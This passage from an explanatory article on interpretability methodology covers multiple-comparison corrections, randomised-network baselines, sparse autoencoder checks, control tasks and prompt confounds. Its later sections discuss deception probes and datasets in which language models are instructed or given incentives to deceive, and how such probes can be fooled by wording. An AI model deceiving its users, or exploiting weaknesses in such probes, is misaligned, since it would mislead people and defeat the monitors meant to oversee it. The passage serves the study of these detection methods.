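- For education and income, the largest shift in the whole study failed, and so did every other layer.

A heat map of average shifts would have highlighted the wrong layers by the study's own test, because a few items that vary a lot can produce a large average. But layers 1 and 8 didn't pass when pairs were the units of analysis, so these cases are stronger evidence against trusting the largest shift than for trusting the layers chosen in its place.

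A further problem is that the researcher noticed layer 1 in the first sweep, which included race and religion. The later test of layer 1 on race and religion (p = 0.016) therefore reuses the data that suggested it. For the three types added afterwards, the p-values were 0.77, 0.033 and 0.12, and none was significant after correction.

Earlier work makes both layers plausible without confirming either. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) changed one word in prompts such as "Asian student" and patched Llama 3.2 1B as it answered exam questions. The largest effects came from the multilayer perceptrons in layers 1 to 3 and from attention in layers 9 to 11. The sweep of Mistral patched only attention, so the early perceptron result is little evidence about its layer 1. However, Poonia and Jain also found a strong effect in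 the first attention layer of a small Qwen model. The match at layer 11 is weaker than it looks because that layer is about two thirds of the way through the 16-layer Llama model but only a third of the way through Mistral.

### Too few pairs for a sweep

All six sweeps failed, but this is weak evidence that the model ignores the groups. For race and ideology, the measured effect at layer 11 is 0.93 standard deviations across pairs. If that is the true size, a corrected sweep of 32 layers with 12 pairs would detect it only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 21 pairs, or about 62 if the effect were 0.5 standard deviations.

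Asking more questions about each pair won't increase the number of non-overlapping pairs. Drawing more pairs from the same groups won't help either, because the 30 groups for race and ideology can form at most 15 pairs that don't overlap. A larger study would need more attributes or finer divisions of the existing ones.

Patching one layer at a time could also miss information that several layers hold redundantly. When the researcher patched layers 11 and 18 together for age and party, the p-value fell only from 0.019 to 0.016. The researcher did not try this for education and income, where fidelity is high but no layer passed.

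All of the patching was on Mistral-7B. The researcher could also run the layer 11 test for race and ideology on Qwen3-8B-Base, but would first have to decide which layer to test, since the head with high fidelity across types is in layer 33 in that model. Choosing the layer before patching would keep the new test as free of selection as the original.

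## What a correction for multiple comparisons cannot repair

A correction for multiple comparisons limits how often chance alone produces a result, but it can't show that a real result means what the researcher thinks it means. An analysis can find real signals even in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

### Sentiment in a network with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, later revised, is named after the fMRI study of a dead fish. The researchers replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. At each layer, they averaged the token vectors in each sentence and calculated the principal components, the directions in which the averages vary most. They correlated each component with whether the review was positive or negative, and marked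 every correlation with p below 0.05. Simple probes trained on each layer also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

The coloured cells are weak evidence. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 reaches p < 0.05, but a Bonferroni correction for the map's 640 cells would raise the threshold to about 0.23. The researchers deliberately left the map uncorrected, and they don't expect its correlations to remain significant after correction.

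The probe's success, by contrast, need not be luck. A random network still gives each word a fixed vector, so "terrible" enters the first layer as the same numbers every time. Random layers scramble this information without destroying all of it, and the average over a sentence keeps a trace of the sentence's words. A probe can learn which traces go with bad reviews.

If the researcher shuffles the labels and retrains the probe, its accuracy will fall to chance, clearly below its accuracy with the real labels. The resulting p-value is correct, but it only lets the researcher reject the null hypothesis that the activations are unrelated to sentiment. That hypothesis is false even for a network with random weights. The researcher wanted to reject the hypothesis that the model has learned nothing about sentiment.

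### Testing against randomised networks

The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised networks and count how many do at least as well as the trained one. The p-value has the same formula as in a permutation test, with randomised networks in place of shuffles. The paper tests this with 100 randomised networks on three tasks.

| What the probe predicts | Trained model compared with guessing | Compared with 100 randomised networks |
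|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 review sentences, BERT | Every layer far better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences, BERT | Every layer better, with a peak in the middle | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M | Far better even before the first layer | Final layers significantly better |

At the 5% level, the sentiment result means that at least five of the 100 randomised networks matched the trained model at every layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage grew towards the later layers and a few telling words may be enough to classify most film reviews. The researchers also warn against concluding that BERT's outer layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the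 first layer, and it survives a pass through random layers.

For the place names, the researchers kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained model finished about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones. Even a gap of seven percentage points would produce that figure if the randomised networks had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

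A scan of many layers still needs a correction when the model is compared with randomised networks. With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so no layer of a 12-layer model could pass Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0042. The researcher can avoid this problem by using the maximum statistic, which means putting each layer's scores on a common scale, using all 101 networks (the model and the 100 randomised ones), and keeping each network's highest score across layers.

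### Four ways an explanation can fail

The random BERT combines two of the four failures that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes. One is estimation error, which includes any result that would change with new prompts, random seeds or settings. A scan that picks layer 11 because of chance variation in 40 prompt pairs has this problem. Corrections, held-out data and larger samples all help reduce it.

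A correction also cannot repair a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what they claim. A probe's accuracy measures whether a property can be read from the model's activations, but a researcher may report it as evidence that the model computes the property. The choice of token position can create the same mismatch. Braun uses probes to look for signs that a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. These probes read activations only before the answer. Activations after the answer also reflect the probability the model assigned to it, so a probe there could simply detect questions that the model answers well.

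A separate problem is poor fit, where even the best explanation of the kind being tested describes the model badly. Suppose the best deception probe in a scan has an AUROC of 0.60 on 1,000 replies, half of them deceptive. That is more than five standard errors above chance, enough to pass Bonferroni's correction for 640 cells, yet the probe ranks an honest reply above a deceptive one 40% of the time. The model may encode deception in a form that no linear probe can read, and the p-value would not show this.

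The paper treats the remaining failure, non-identifiability, as the deepest. It occurs when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, so that collecting more data of the same kind can't show which is right. In the earlier example, either layer 9 or layer 14 can supply the correct answer. If the answer is 0 or 1 and the model outputs 1 whenever either layer writes 1, one researcher can blank out layer 14, find that the model still answers perfectly, and conclude that layer 9 supplies the answer. Another can blank out layer 9 and conclude on the same grounds that layer 14 does.

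| Explanation | Predicts ordinary outputs | Predicts the output when layer 9 is forced to 1 | Predicts the output when layer 14 is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9 alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Layer 14 alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Either layer is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple and both are wrong. The third is revealed only by a different experiment, in which we force a 1 when the correct answer is 0. In this example we know which layers to force, but finding the right interventions in a large model is an unsolved problem.

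Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network, that computed the function perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 536 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

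These are toy networks, so the numbers may not apply to language models. The count fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on up to four functions at once, and a language model learns far more than four. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in just the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so greater size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

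### Sparse autoencoders and random weights

Sparse autoencoders, like probes, give good results on random networks. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call the entries latents and hope each one stands for a single concept. To check, they have a language model describe a latent from examples of text that activate it, then use the description to judge where the latent is active in other text.

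*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to randomised versions of them. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The descriptions therefore seem to depend on tokens having consistent vectors, which even a random network provides.

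Latents in randomised networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. The standard score didn't capture this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score can't show that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest model.

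How the researcher randomises the network matters too. Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and this gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's original starting weights did. They suspect that the size of the weights explains this. A difference between the trained model and its starting weights could therefore reflect only the scale of the activations.

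Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the comparison by keeping the trained model and randomising part of the autoencoder. Their partly random versions scored 0.87 for description quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when used as probes. However, one of the most successful versions was only loosely random, because each dictionary entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so up to 36% of its squared length could come from training.

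The test on artificial data is more worrying because the correct answer was known. The activations were built from 3,200 features, all equally common. One widely used type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the features. Another type recovered nearly all of them, so this failure isn't inevitable, but the explained variance did not reveal it.

### Control tasks

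An older method tests the probe instead of the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. They call the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

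The type of probe made a large difference. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its tiny gain in accuracy came with a much greater ability to memorise. The choice between ELMo's two layers also looked different once they considered selectivity:

| What the linear probe reads | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
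|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors after an untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe for parts of speech is most accurate on layer 1, and on layer 2 it is barely more accurate than on an untrained network. But words are harder to identify from layer 2, so a probe there probably relies more on information the model computed from context. This weakens the case for preferring layer 1, though it doesn't establish that layer 2 represents parts of speech better.

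Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb. A probe then does best by pure memorisation, which makes the control task unlike real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts scored 74% on a control task. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the study, but the paper's other tests contradicted that ranking.

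The same idea works for token positions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, which measures how much a probe can gain this way. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which tests whether the probe can tell successes from failures there. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

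Since these comparisons have different null hypotheses, a paper should name the one it used:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Do the activations have any relation to the label? |
| Network with all weights random | Is there more than the input and the architecture would provide? |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Network with one random block | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
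| Control task | How much can the probe gain by memorising words or positions? |
| Partly random autoencoder | Did training the autoencoder improve the result? |

### When the label and the wording go together

None of these comparisons removes a confound in the prompts. In the invented scan, the label always matches the wording of the opening instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses this design for one of its datasets. Even if the tokens after the instruction are identical, attention carries information about the instruction to them. A probe that responds to the word "deceive" will therefore score the deceptive prompt higher in most pairs, whether or not the model represents deception as such.

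A sign-flip test will correctly show that this difference isn't due to chance. Collecting more pairs only makes the confounded difference more statistically significant. Calibrating the scan on meaningless labels won't expose the problem either, because assigning the labels in each pair by coin toss breaks the link between label and wording.

Testing a probe on new cases can reveal that it responds to something other than the intended concept. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that ascribes human-like motives to models, tested published deception probes on harmless falsehoods, in which the model answered sarcastically, played a medieval peasant who couldn't have known the truth, or translated a deceptive line supplied by the prompt. The probes often classed these replies as deceptive, so they seem to respond partly to falsehood or framing rather than to an intention to mislead.

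Another option is to leave out the instruction. The second dataset in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* gives the model an incentive to deceive, and a language model then sorts the replies into honest and deceptive ones. This removes the instruction as a confound, but the scenario can become one, because some scenarios may produce most of the lies. A researcher can avoid this by sampling many replies to each prompt and comparing honest and deceptive replies to the same prompt, if the model produces both. In this dataset, the model rarely made up false statements without further intervention.

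Braun offers a useful standard for comparing two sets of text, which is that if the effect under study were absent, a reader who saw only the text should not be able to tell which set an item came from. Many datasets for detecting memorised text fail this test because the texts the model saw are older than the others and cover different topics. A researcher can run a similar check on a deception scan by training a classifier on the prompts' words alone. If the classifier separates honest from deceptive prompts perfectly, a high probe score is no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond wording.

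A confound can affect some layers more than others, so a peak in the middle layers may come from the confound alone. In Braun's tests on Pythia models, a probe's ability to read ordinary differences between texts varied by as much as 29 percentage points across layers. In simulations where such differences became easier to read with depth, a method that assumed they were equally easy to read at every layer reported contamination 72% of the time when there was none.

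A better design varies the wording independently of the label. For instance, some honest prompts could say "do not deceive the user", and some deceptive ones could avoid the word "deceive". The researcher should then test the probe on instructions whose wording was not in its training data. This design protects only against confounds the researcher thought of.

### Prompts are cheap

Some interpretability researchers may doubt that they need significance tests, because they can generate thousands of prompts overnight with a program, while brain imaging researchers have to recruit people. With 10,000 independent pairs, the standard error is 0.01 standard deviations, so chance is no longer much of a concern.

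The objection holds for estimation error in a single model. If fresh prompts are plentiful, retesting the best cell on new ones is simpler and more convincing than an elaborate correction. But with that many prompts, almost any difference is significant. An average difference of 0.05 standard deviations would pass Bonferroni's threshold for 640 cells, even though the deceptive prompt would score higher in only about 52% of pairs. The researcher should therefore report the size of the effect and compare it with a suitable baseline. Generated prompts may also share a template or an author, and independent models are still scarce, however many prompts there are.

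Baselines also often take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and a probe study can get them without retraining the model. Sparse autoencoders take longer. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours to train each one on a single GPU, so 20 would take ten days. *Dead Salmons* does not apply its requirements to exploratory work, since a researcher looking for ideas doesn't have to test each one.

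### Effects are often huge

A correction adds little for the many probes that score far above chance, such as when the best layer has an AUROC of 0.99 on hundreds of independent prompts. But chance is often the wrong baseline. The probe on ELMo's first layer was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the untrained network.

Some effects are so much larger than the right baseline that the difference is clear without a p-value. Jiang removed all the linearly readable information about a task from one layer in each of two pretrained models. The models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, but lost less than 3% when the same number of random directions was removed instead.

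### Interventions don't settle everything

The third objection is that patching avoids these problems because it changes the model instead of reading from it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a method that looks for a proposed algorithm inside a network. The researcher trains a map meant to find where the network stores one of the algorithm's variables, then swaps that part of the activations between two prompts and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

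The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible non-linear map, the method matched the algorithm perfectly in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Under fairly mild assumptions, Sutter and colleagues also prove that some map will match any given algorithm to any given network that solves the task. A match found with a sufficiently flexible map can therefore come from the map rather than the network.

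Linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training, so the method remains informative when the map is simple. Ordinary activation patching doesn't train a map, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

Deleting the direction that a probe uses disables that probe, but the model may store the same information in other directions and still use it. An unchanged output therefore doesn't show that the model didn't need the information, though researchers often take it as a sign of this. When Jiang trained a new probe after such a deletion, it was as accurate as the old one (0.988 compared with 0.987 in one model). Jiang's figures of 71% and 89% come from repeating the deletion until no linear probe could beat chance, which reversed the earlier impression that the representations were unimportant.

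Interventions can show that the activation at a cell affects the output on a given kind of prompt. The evidence is that patching a cell chosen in advance changes the output more than a comparable meaningless patch does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that such an effect has a single correct value. But it disputes the further claim that the mechanism is located at that cell, because another part of the network might do the same job.
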